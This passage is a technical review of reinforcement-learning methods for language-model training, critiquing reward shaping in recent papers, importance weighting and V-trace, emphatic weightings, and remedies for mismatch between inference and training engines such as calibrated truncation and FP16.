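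*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) takes its scores from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average outcome reward from each score and adds the result to the credit for the tactic's first token.

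An appendix relates these scores to an ideal potential, the chance that an unfinished proof can still succeed. It also constructs a potential for each proof by setting the final potential to zero and working backwards. This construction works for any sequence of rewards on a single proof, so it is not evidence of invariance. Both a successful five-tactic proof and one that fails at the third tactic start from the same theorem statement, which can have only one potential, but the construction requires −5 for the first proof and 0.4 for the second.

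Kim and Yun call the ideal potential a "normative model" that motivates the design of their reward. They do not claim that the reward is invariant, and they explicitly disclaim any formal guarantee. Their algorithm would fall outside the theorem anyway, because it credits each tactic only with its own score. They also tried crediting tactics with later rewards, but this solved fewer problems on the MiniF2F benchmark (57.5 per cent instead of 59.2 per cent, with 64 attempts per problem).

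A potential can also depend on the policy. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), the potential measures how well the agent predicted its next observation. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not apply, because the potential changes with the agent's predictions. It also notes that the total reward can hide how strongly the rewards affect training. Rises and falls in the potential largely cancel in the total, but the algorithm normalises the individual changes, so they can still dominate the update.

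### Missing and altered terms

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train an agent that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. During training, they ask the agent for an answer just before it uses this tool and again after it has reasoned about the result. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first.

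This resembles a difference of potentials, but it lacks the terms for the start and end of the response. An agent that is wrong before using the tool and right afterwards receives 2, while an agent that is right both times receives 0 for an equally good final answer. The algorithm also applies this credit to the reasoning before the tool call, so it can reinforce a bad first guess that the tool later corrects. Applying the credit only to the text after the first answer would remove the incentive to guess badly first, because the first score would be a valid baseline.

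The method also drops this credit when the tool makes the answer worse, although the final-answer reward still penalises the tool call. Rewarding improvement without penalising deterioration was the mistake in the bicycle experiment. Here the agent cannot exploit it by alternately worsening and improving its answer, because the method compares only one pair of answers per response, even if the agent uses the tool several times.

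Feng and colleagues call the connection with shaping a soundness argument rather than a guarantee of invariance, because GRPO normalises the reward over the group and the intermediate answers only approximate the value of a state. Both reasons are correct, but the missing terms would break the invariance even without these problems.

The method of Hounwanou and colleagues has a less obvious gap. The language model divides a task into subgoals and scores progress towards the current one. The program computes the potentials before and after each step for the same subgoal, even if the agent has just completed it. The next step then starts from the potential for the new subgoal. If progress was 1 on the old subgoal and is 0 on the new one, the program never subtracts the 1, so the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. The proof is correct while the subgoal stays fixed, but the potentials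 no longer cancel when it changes. Their pilot experiment could not reveal this because they had switched shaping off to save computation and the agent never advanced to a second subgoal.

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up policy invariance. They divide a response into segments, have the model answer immediately several times at each boundary, and define the potential Φ as the share of these answers that are correct. The process reward for each segment is γₖΦ(after) − Φ(before), where γₖ falls from 1 to as low as 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The outcome reward has no such discount, so the potentials do not cancel, and long segments are penalized.

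Ai and colleagues prove, instead of invariance, that a right response always has a higher total reward than a wrong one if the weight on the process reward is below 0.5. They use a weight of 0.3. As with the thinking reward, this result compares individual responses and does not ensure that a more accurate policy has a higher average reward.

### What the measured gains show

Three of the papers compare their method with GRPO on the outcome reward alone. The table shows some of their results as percentages of problems solved.

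| Paper | Model and test | Outcome reward only | With process reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, five science and general reasoning benchmarks | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths benchmarks | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Kim and Yun | STP-Lean, MiniF2F, 64 attempts | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Kim and Yun | STP-Lean, ProofNet, 64 attempts | 19.0 | 19.0 |
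| Ai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, five maths benchmarks | 74.4 | 77.5 |

The gains from the thinking reward can't come from a valid potential, because the algorithm gives each response a single advantage and a valid potential would have cancelled out. Any gain came from rewarding some right answers more than others, which the claimed theorem rules out.

The Lean results are harder to interpret. The process reward added between 0 and 1.4 percentage points across two models, two benchmarks and two settings for the number of attempts, with reported standard deviations as high as 1 point. Step-by-step credit may explain the improvement, but the process reward also changes the objective, which may explain it too.

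Ai and colleagues improved average accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 points on three models and shortened responses by 23 to 32 per cent. The change to the objective was intended to shorten responses, but the reason accuracy rose is less clear. Their main ablation varies the lower limit on γₖ from 0.7 to 0.95 but has no run with γₖ fixed at 1, which would have separated the effect of step-by-step credit from that of the length penalty.

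Feng and colleagues report an average of 68.1 per cent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best earlier agent of the same kind. To isolate the tool reward, they replaced the difference between the two scores with their sum, and accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 67.5 per cent. But the sum rewards the agent for writing down its answer early, and in training this version ended up below ordinary GRPO. The 4.5-point drop therefore probably overstates how much the difference-based reward helps compared with no tool reward.

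## Importance weights for data from another policy

Unlike potential-based shaping, importance weighting leaves the rewards unchanged. It uses attempts by a behaviour policy, μ, to evaluate or improve a different target policy, π. A plain average of the returns from those attempts would estimate the value of μ, so importance weighting gives more weight to attempts that π would produce more often than μ would, and less weight to those it would produce less often.

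### The identity and its conditions

Suppose the agent makes a single decision, and action a earns f(a). The expected reward under the target policy is

Σ π(a) f(a) = Σ μ(a) × [π(a)/μ(a)] × f(a).

The two sides are equal because μ(a) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over the behaviour policy's actions, with each reward multiplied by the *importance ratio* π(a)/μ(a). A designer who has only the behaviour policy's data can therefore estimate the target policy's expected reward without bias.

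For a longer attempt, the weight is the probability of the whole attempt under π divided by its probability under μ. Both probabilities contain the same factors for the starting state and for the environment's transitions. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) points out that the transition factors cancel, so only the policies' own probabilities remain:

w = [π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × …

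The designer doesn't need to know how the environment works, but both policies must act in the same environment. If the data come from a simulator and the agent will run on a real machine, the transition factors differ and do not cancel.

The same weight corrects a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected return fastest. If the algorithm multiplies each attempt's contribution by w, the average update equals the gradient of the original objective.

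Importance weighting requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Suppose the behaviour policy in the three-state example always stays in s₀, and the target policy always goes forward. Every attempt then has a weight of 0, so the estimate is 0 instead of 0.9, however much data the designer collects.

The designer must also know the behaviour policy's probabilities. In the earlier example with a weight of 100, the behaviour policy went forward one time in ten, so two forward moves had a weight of 10 × 10. If the logged probability were mistakenly 0.2, the weight would be 5 × 5 = 25, and the estimate would average 0.01 × 25 × 0.9 = 0.225 instead of 0.9.

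### Why long episodes are a problem

Even a small difference between the policies matters if there are enough decisions. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. They average 1, and their squares average 1.04. If every decision is like this, the average squared weight after T decisions is 1.04ᵀ, which is about 1.5 after 10 decisions, 50 after 100 and 10¹⁷ after 1,000.

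The average weight is still 1, but hardly any attempt has a weight near 1. After 1,000 decisions, an attempt with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of (1.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰⁰, or about one billionth. The average depends on extremely rare attempts with enormous weights, and a real dataset will almost certainly contain none of these attempts.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the importance sampling estimate grows exponentially with episode length, at a rate that depends on how much the two policies differ. They also prove that the estimate converges to zero almost surely as episodes get longer, even though it is unbiased at every length.

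One improvement is to weight each reward only by the ratios of the decisions made up to that point. Later decisions cannot affect an earlier reward, and their ratios average 1, so omitting them causes no bias. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of attempts, which reduces variance but introduces some bias. However, *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that with H decisions, the squared error of the first method can grow as fast as 2ᴴ, and the second can need on the order of 2ᴴ attempts to reduce its error by a constant factor.

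With continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, the importance weight for even a single decision can have infinite variance. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* notes that this can happen even when both policies draw their actions from normal distributions, for example if the two distributions have the same mean but the target policy's variance is at least twice the behaviour policy's.

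### V-trace: capping the ratios

The usual response is to cap the ratios. In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), many machines generate attempts and send them to a central learner, which trains the agent. By the time an attempt arrives, the learner's policy may be several updates ahead of the one that produced it. The machines therefore send the behaviour policy's action probabilities with each attempt, and the learner uses them to correct for the difference with a method called V-trace.

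V-trace estimates the value function V of the target policy. Its basic quantity is the temporal-difference error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which measures how much better a step turned out than the current estimates predicted. The new estimate for the first state is

V(s₀) + ρ₀δ₀ + γc₀ρ₁δ₁ + γ²c₀c₁ρ₂δ₂ + …

Both ρₜ and cₜ are the importance ratio at step t, capped at ρ̄ and c̄ respectively. The theory requires ρ̄ ≥ c̄. Each term contains only one ρ, so large ratios multiply together only through the c's, and the product of the c's cannot exceed 1 when c̄ = 1.

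Learning comes to rest when the weighted error ρδ averages zero in every state. Under the behaviour policy, action a contributes to this average with a total weight of μ(a|s) × min(ρ̄, π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), which equals min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)). The resting point is therefore the value function of the policy whose probabilities are proportional to these weights:

π_ρ̄(a|s) = min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b|s), π(b|s)).

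If the cap is high enough never to bind, this is the target policy. As the cap approaches zero, it becomes the behaviour policy.

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the target policy with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The uncapped ratios are 1/9 and 9.

| Cap ρ̄ | Weights of the two actions | Policy that V-trace evaluates | Estimated value |
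| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1/9 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/9 and 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| 9 or more | 1/9 and 9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.90 |

In the row for a cap of 1, the average weighted error is 0.9 × 1/9 × (0 − V) + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − V) = 0.1 − 0.2V, which is zero at V = 0.5. The target policy's true value is 0.9, and no amount of data will correct the estimate.

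The other cap, c̄, does not appear in the formula for π_ρ̄. The weights c only multiply later errors, which average zero at the fixed point once weighted by ρ. Changing c̄ therefore affects how quickly information about later rewards reaches earlier states, but not the final values.

*rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast code for such calculations, describes a smaller c̄ as reducing variance but increasing bias. During training, a smaller c̄ makes each estimate rely more on the current, inaccurate V, so the estimate is more biased. This bias disappears as V converges, so the description is consistent with the theorem.

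The theorem assumes that the algorithm stores a separate value for every state. To prove convergence, Espeholt and colleagues also assume that the agent keeps visiting every state and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes*, later proved the first convergence rate for V-trace. In a simplified version that updates all states at once, the expected squared error after k updates is roughly proportional to 1/k. This error is relative to the value of π_ρ̄, so the bias from the cap remains.

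In practice, the bias may be worth accepting. Espeholt and colleagues tried values of 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, and 1 worked best, although it causes the most bias of the three. They also compared V-trace with weaker corrections on five tasks in a 3D game world. To make the data older, they drew half of each batch from a store of past attempts. With this older data, V-trace had the highest final return on four of the five tasks. In a game of laser tag it scored 34.5, compared with 2.8 for no correction and 26.4 for a version that applied the ratios only to the policy update.

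These results don't show that a cap of 1 is harmless in general. If the behaviour policy is only a few updates old, most ratios are close to 1 and π_ρ̄ is close to π. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) describes V-trace's successes as coming from settings where the two policies differ only mildly. The policies in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ far more than that.

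### Correcting the actions but not the states

Another error remains even without a cap. When V-trace updates the policy, it multiplies the update in each state by the ratio for the action taken there. This corrects for the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in that state. But the states still come from the behaviour policy, which may rarely visit the states where the target policy spends most of its time.

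Many algorithms use this shortcut. An influential early one is OffPAC, which Degris, White and Sutton introduced in 2012 with a proof that the shortcut was sound. They later published an erratum restricting the proof to policies that store separate action probabilities for every state. In *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018), Imani, Graves and White found the correct gradient for any differentiable policy, including neural networks.

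Their objective is the target policy's value averaged over the states in the behaviour policy's data. Let d(s) be the share of the data that comes from state s. The gradient is

∇J_μ = Σ_s m(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where the *emphatic weighting* m satisfies

m(s′) = d(s′) + γ Σ_s m(s) Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s, a),

and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A state's weight is its own share of the data plus a discounted contribution from every state that leads to it under the target policy.

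A change of behaviour in one state also changes the values of the states that lead to it. Differentiating V(s) gives one term for the policy's choice in s and another for the change in the values of the next states. Repeating this step for each later state and summing the results gives the weights m(s). OffPAC leaves out the second term, so it weights states by d(s) instead of m(s).

Imani and colleagues show the consequences in an environment with a starting point and two rooms. From the start, "left" leads to room A and "right" to room B. Going left in room A earns 2, going right in room B earns 1, and the other action in each room earns nothing. The episode then ends. The policy receives the same input in both rooms, so it must use the same action probabilities in both. The best policy is always to go left, which earns 2.

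Half the data comes from the start. The behaviour policy goes left a quarter of the time, so room A makes up 0.125 of the data and room B 0.375. The target policy begins close to the optimum, going left 90 per cent of the time everywhere. The table shows how strongly each weighting pushes the policy towards "left" in the rooms, counting 2 for room A and −1 for room B.

| Weighting | Room A | Room B | Push towards "left" |
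| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the data, d | 0.125 | 0.375 | 2 × 0.125 − 0.375 = −0.125 |
| Emphatic, m | 0.575 | 0.425 | 2 × 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.725 |

With the data's own weights, the policy learns to go right in the rooms, because most of the data come from room B. Once it goes left there less than a third of the time, room A is worth less than room B, so the policy learns to go right from the start state as well. It ends up always going right, for a return of 1, down from an expected return of 1.63 before training. With emphatic weights, it converges to always going left.

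The experiment used exact values, so neither noise nor bad value estimates caused this failure. DPG, a widely used method for robot control, showed the same kind of failure in a version with continuous actions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof based on the experiment. It adds a bonus for random choices to ensure that the objective has a resting point, and shows that OffPAC's update does not converge to such a point, except possibly at a single isolated bonus size.

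They also explain the failure by noting that OffPAC's update is, at any given moment, the exact gradient of an objective that weights the states differently, and that some of those weights can be negative. In the example, room A initially has a weight of 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.9) = −0.325, so lowering the value of this room, which has the larger reward, increases the objective.

### When the state weighting does not matter

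OffPAC and its successors still often work well. Graves and colleagues explain that if a policy has separate parameters for each state, the total gradient is zero only when the gradient in every state is zero. The stationary points are therefore the same under any weighting that gives every state a non-zero weight. If the policy in the example could tell the rooms apart, it would learn to go left in A and right in B under either weighting.

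The same holds for a neural network that is flexible enough to bring the gradient to zero in every state at once. This may explain why the shortcut does little harm in large networks, but the condition is hard to verify for a particular network. A larger network also doesn't help an agent whose observations are the same in two different situations, as with the two rooms.

Where the weighting does matter, it is hard to correct. The averages in J_μ suit an agent that might switch to the target policy partway through an episode. The original objective J counts only the value at the start, so d must be zero everywhere except the start. Graves and colleagues show how to do this with a running estimate of the emphatic weight, which at step t becomes γᵗ times the product of all the earlier importance ratios. Correcting the state weighting exactly therefore brings back the product that made long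 episodes unmanageable.

The running estimate also becomes biased when the target policy changes, because it still contains ratios from older versions of the policy. In an 11-state version of the example, an agent using the running estimate did noticeably worse than one using the true weights. A partial correction can be a reasonable compromise, since weights halfway between d and m were enough to reach the optimum in the three-state version.

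Jiang and colleagues tested emphatic weights on 57 Atari games and raised the median score from 403 to 497 per cent of human performance. But they capped the ratios in most versions of the weights to reduce variance, so this gain is not evidence for the exact correction.

### What each correction preserves

Exact importance weights preserve the expected update at every setting of the policy's parameters, which is the strong form of the third level of invariance. They also make the estimated value of each policy correct on average, so the expected estimates rank the policies in the same order as their true values.

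Capping importance weights changes the expected update and, for a fixed target policy, the value that learning converges to. It can also change how policies rank. Suppose three actions give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the behaviour policy chooses them 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the time. A policy that takes the first action 20 per cent of the time and the third 80 per cent has an expected reward of 0.8, but V-trace with a cap of 1 converges to 0.33. For a policy that always takes the second action, V-trace converges to the correct value of 0.5, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

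The set of optimal policies stays the same, however, if the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability and nothing restricts the choice of policy. The policy that V-trace evaluates then uses the same actions as the target policy, but with different probabilities. A policy is optimal when it uses only optimal actions, so either both policies are optimal or neither is. This argument fails if the objective includes an entropy bonus, as it did in IMPALA, because the probabilities then matter too.

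If the policy can adjust its behaviour separately in every state and the data cover every state, correcting only the actions preserves the resting points, which is the weaker form of the third level. If states share parameters, this correction may not preserve even the optimal policy, as in the two-room example.

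## When the sampler and the trainer disagree in language-model training

Engineers usually need importance weights because their data come from an older policy. In language-model training, they can need them even for data from the current policy, because a fast inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both engines load the same parameters, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

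The differences start with rounding. A computer rounds after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The inference engine works token by token and the training engine processes the whole response in parallel, so they add in different orders. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse. They send each token through a few of many sub-networks, or experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts they pick.

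Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. On average, the two engines routed a token to different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer for only 8 per cent of tokens. The engines' log-odds for a token, log(p/(1 − p)), differed by more than 1 for 1.13 per cent of sampled tokens, against 0.028 per cent in a comparable "dense" model (one without experts).

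Let μ be the inference engine's policy and π the training engine's. The algorithm computes gradients for π from responses that μ wrote, so training that looks on-policy is not. If the responses also come from older parameters, the ratio for a response y has two parts:

π_new(y)/μ_old(y) = [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] × [π_old(y)/μ_old(y)].

The left bracket measures staleness, and the right bracket measures the mismatch between engines. Standard GRPO computes only the staleness ratio, token by token.

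Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, bound the gradient error from ignoring this mismatch. For rewards of 0 or 1, the error is at most 2BΔT², where T is the response length, Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two engines give to any set of next tokens, and B is an upper bound on the size of the gradient of one token's log-probability. One factor of T arises because every token contributes to the gradient, and the other because small differences between the engines accumulate along the response.

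### The unbiased correction and its length problem

The exact remedy is to weight each response by W = π(y)/μ(y), the product of its token ratios, which makes the update unbiased.

Suppose each token's log-ratio has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, independent across the 10,000 tokens of a response. The log of W then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. If the noise is normal and the average weight is 1, the median weight is e⁻², or about 0.14, and the average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55. A batch of 512 responses is then equivalent to only about nine equally weighted ones. The average squared weight is only about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens but about 9 million for 40,000.

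In practice, token errors are not independent, but the spread of the log-ratio still grows with response length. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found this growth when both engines used BF16, the usual 16-bit number format.

### Token ratios, caps and masks

The most common shortcut weights each token by its own ratio, wₜ, instead of by W. Like OffPAC's shortcut, this corrects the distribution of actions but not of states, which here are the text written so far. It also leaves out the ratios of the later tokens, which correct for how π would have continued the text.

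Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that for a response with advantage A, the token-level gradient differs from the exactly weighted one by at most

|A| (e^D − 1) Σ‖sₜ‖, with D = Σ|log wₜ|,

where sₜ is the gradient of token t's log-probability. The bound is correct but far too loose for long responses. In the example with 10,000 tokens, D is about 160, so e^D is about 10⁶⁹.

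Another option is to keep W but limit it. Truncation replaces W with min(W, C), which biases the average update by −E_μ[(W − C)₊ A ∇log π(y)], where (z)₊ = max(z, 0). Masking drops every response whose W exceeds C, so it loses the whole weight of those responses rather than only the part above C.

With C = 3, only 6 per cent of the responses in the example exceed the limit, but they carry two thirds of the total weight. Truncation keeps 51 per cent of the total weight and masking keeps 33 per cent. Both methods shift the weighting towards responses to which the inference engine assigned relatively high probability.

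A mask that also has a lower limit can discard nearly all responses. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-MoE only on responses with W between 0.5 and 2, the mask removed 95 per cent of responses, even though they averaged only about 300 tokens.

### GSPO's length-normalised ratio

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) tames the product by taking its T-th root, s = W^(1/T), which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, set out what this does to the correction. For responses of length T, weighting samples from μ by s is equivalent, up to a constant, to sampling from

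Q_T(y) ∝ μ(y)^(1−1/T) π(y)^(1/T).

For a single token this is π, but as T grows it approaches μ, so the correction weakens. A response that π is 7.4 times as likely to produce as μ gets a weight of 1.22 if it has 10 tokens and 1.0002 if it has 10,000. Responses with the same average log-ratio get the same weight whatever their length, but their exact weights can differ widely. If the average is 0.001, the exact weight is 1.1 for 100 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

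GSPO usually applies this root to the staleness ratio only, so the mismatch between engines remains uncorrected at any length.

Chen and colleagues replace the root with a fixed function of W that depends on whether the response scored above or below its group's average. For above-average responses the weight is ((1 + W)/2) × e^(1−W), which falls as W rises. An above-average response that the current policy has almost stopped producing gets a weight of 1.36, whereas exact weighting would give it almost 0. This helps the model recover good responses it is losing, but it deliberately moves the update away from the exact gradient.

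### Calibrated truncation

A fixed cap on token ratios treats confident and uncertain tokens very differently. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, Yu and colleagues show that the token's ratio is exactly

w = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

For ε = 1, the ratio is 1.86 when p is 0.5 but only 1.017 when p is 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens, even though the engines disagree about as much on confident ones. In their measurements, the typical size of ε varied by a factor of 1.8 across confidence levels, while the typical size of log w varied by a factor of about 300,000.

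Their method, calibrated importance sampling, caps e^ε at 1 + λ instead. This is the same as capping the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p). With their setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.023 for one with p = 0.99. (For p above 0.995 they stop tightening the cap, because it would otherwise act on rounding errors in the stored probabilities.) The bias is at most

b × E[(1 − p)(e^ε − 1 − λ)₊],

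where b limits the size of a token's gradient. This measures the bias relative to exact token ratios, so the errors from ignoring the rest of the response come on top of it.

### Accepting or rejecting tokens

Li and colleagues try to turn some of the inference engine's tokens into samples from π. At each position they compute M, the largest ratio π/μ over all possible next tokens, and accept the sampled token with probability w/M. This is ordinary rejection sampling, and accepted tokens do follow π. They get a weight of 1, while rejected tokens keep their weight w. (In practice, the method computes M over only the ten tokens that the sampling policy considers most likely.)

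They claim that this introduces no bias, but that is true only of the accepted tokens taken alone. If f is a token's contribution to the gradient, adding the rejected tokens back gives a bias of

(1/M) × E_π[(1 − w) f].

Suppose the sampler chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the trainer's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so M = 1.6, and the method always accepts the first token and accepts the second a quarter of the time. The first token's total weight is 0.5, and the second's is 0.5 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.275. The correct values are 0.8 and 0.2. Discarding the rejected tokens would give 0.5 and 0.125, which are in the correct proportion of four to one.

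The claimed improvement to the error bound has a similar problem. Li and colleagues leave accepted tokens out of D, so a response whose tokens all pass would have an error of zero, even though its exact weight W can be far from 1. If nearly every token passes, the method is almost the same as no correction.

### How the corrections perform

Yu and colleagues compared most of these remedies on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each on 7,473 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K for 87 updates, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks over three random seeds.

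| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens masked outside 0.5 to 5 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Response ratios capped at 2 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Responses masked outside 0.5 to 2 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
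| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16, no correction | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated truncation | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Calibrated truncation had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over token masking on the first two was only about half a point. Yu and colleagues also chose calibrated truncation's settings on Qwen1.5-MoE and left the other methods at their defaults. A test with a fixed cap of 1.13 is more convincing. The fixed cap truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated cap (4.3 per cent compared with 3.8), but average accuracy fell to 8.9 per cent, so the choice of which tokens to truncate matters a great deal.

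Raising small weights was just as harmful. Adding a lower limit on the weights to the calibrated method reduced accuracy from 34.8 to 6.0 per cent. Small weights add almost nothing to the variance, since ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of it in the trained model.

Li and colleagues tested accept-or-reject conversion on Qwen3 models. With GRPO, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 52.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 51.3 to 57.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The conversion also helped when they reused each batch for up to 16 updates. Their theory doesn't explain these gains. On the 8B model without clipping, a weight of 1 for every token gave 47.3 per cent and exact token ratios gave 48.1, but the mixture of the two gave 51.8.

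The effect of staleness on GSPO is less clear. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 1,024 updates and varied the number of updates per batch of responses. When they raised this number from 8 to 32, GSPO's average on six maths benchmarks fell from 49.7 to 46.2 per cent, while GRPO's stayed at 49 and their own method's rose from 49.5 to 51.2. The standard errors were about 1.8 points. GSPO also clips its ratio to within 0.0004 of 1, so the fading correction may not be the cause of GSPO's drop.

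### Removing the mismatch with finer precision

Qi and colleagues argue that engineers should remove the mismatch instead of correcting for it. BF16 covers a wide range of numbers but spaces them coarsely, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format also uses 16 bits, but its next number after 1 is about 1.00098, which makes it eight times as precise. Because FP16 has a smaller range, small gradients can round to zero. The standard solution is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

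If using FP16 made the token noise in the earlier example eight times smaller, the standard deviation of log W would fall from 2 to 0.25 and the average squared weight from 55 to 1.06. The exact correction would then be practical even for 10,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues measured an even larger improvement: the sequence-level mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

To test whether this stabilises training, they selected 1,460 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 20 to 80 per cent of its attempts. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. They ran the test in two frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

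In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73 per cent accuracy in VeRL and 84 per cent in Oat, then collapsed. Capping token ratios delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent. Masking whole responses with W above 3 kept training stable but slow, and accuracy reached at most 95 per cent. In FP16, accuracy reached 99 per cent, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared, and the simple policy gradient with exact weights outperformed every BF16 method.

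FP16 also addresses a problem that importance weights cannot. Exact weights make the update unbiased for the training engine's policy π, but users receive responses from the inference engine's policy μ, and the best parameters for π may not be the best for μ. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap and cite the difference between 95 and 99 per cent as evidence of it. But the masked run also discarded data and learned more slowly, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gap's effect.

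For mixture-of-experts models, engineers can also record which experts the inference engine chose and make the training engine use the same ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training collapsed when no remedy was applied. Reusing the recorded expert choices and accept-or-reject conversion each reduced the instability, and training was most stable when the two were combined.

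### Damping it with a smaller learning rate

Zhang and colleagues dispute that precision is the root cause. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems, using each batch for a single update. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. Rounding error alone would not depend on the learning rate, so they conclude that large, noisy updates push the model into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects.

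They justify smaller steps with a standard inequality. For a small learning rate η, the expected improvement from one update is at least roughly

η‖∇J‖² + η⟨∇J, bias⟩ − ½Lη²(variance + ‖bias‖²),

where L limits the curvature of the objective. Reducing η tenfold makes the last term a hundred times smaller but the others only ten times smaller. Small steps therefore suppress noise. They do not correct the average direction, so if the update is biased, its resting points stay where the bias put them.

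Starting with a small learning rate would waste time, so Zhang and colleagues start at the full rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They set the interval to 1.8 times the number of steps before response length suddenly rises from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. On the 4B model the rise came at step 110, and intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse but 250 did not. On Qwen3-8B-Base it came at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 is therefore based on two models from the same family.

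### What causes the collapse

The two groups obtained opposite results with the same remedies.

| Remedy | Qi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped token ratios | Collapsed | Stable |
| Masking | Stable (whole responses) | Collapsed (single tokens) |
| FP16 | Stable | Collapsed |

Their experiments differ in model, data, updates per batch and ratio limits (3 for Qi and colleagues' mask and 2 for Zhang and colleagues), so the table does not show which difference matters. But each group has one result that the other's explanation must account for.

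Qi and colleagues kept training in BF16 and changed only the inference engine, to 32-bit precision. Training became stable, although generation was almost three times slower. The mismatch must have contributed to the collapse in that setting, since the optimiser had not changed. However, finer precision does not always prevent collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that training still collapsed in FP16, but that their learning-rate schedule prevented this with the same interval they had used in BF16.

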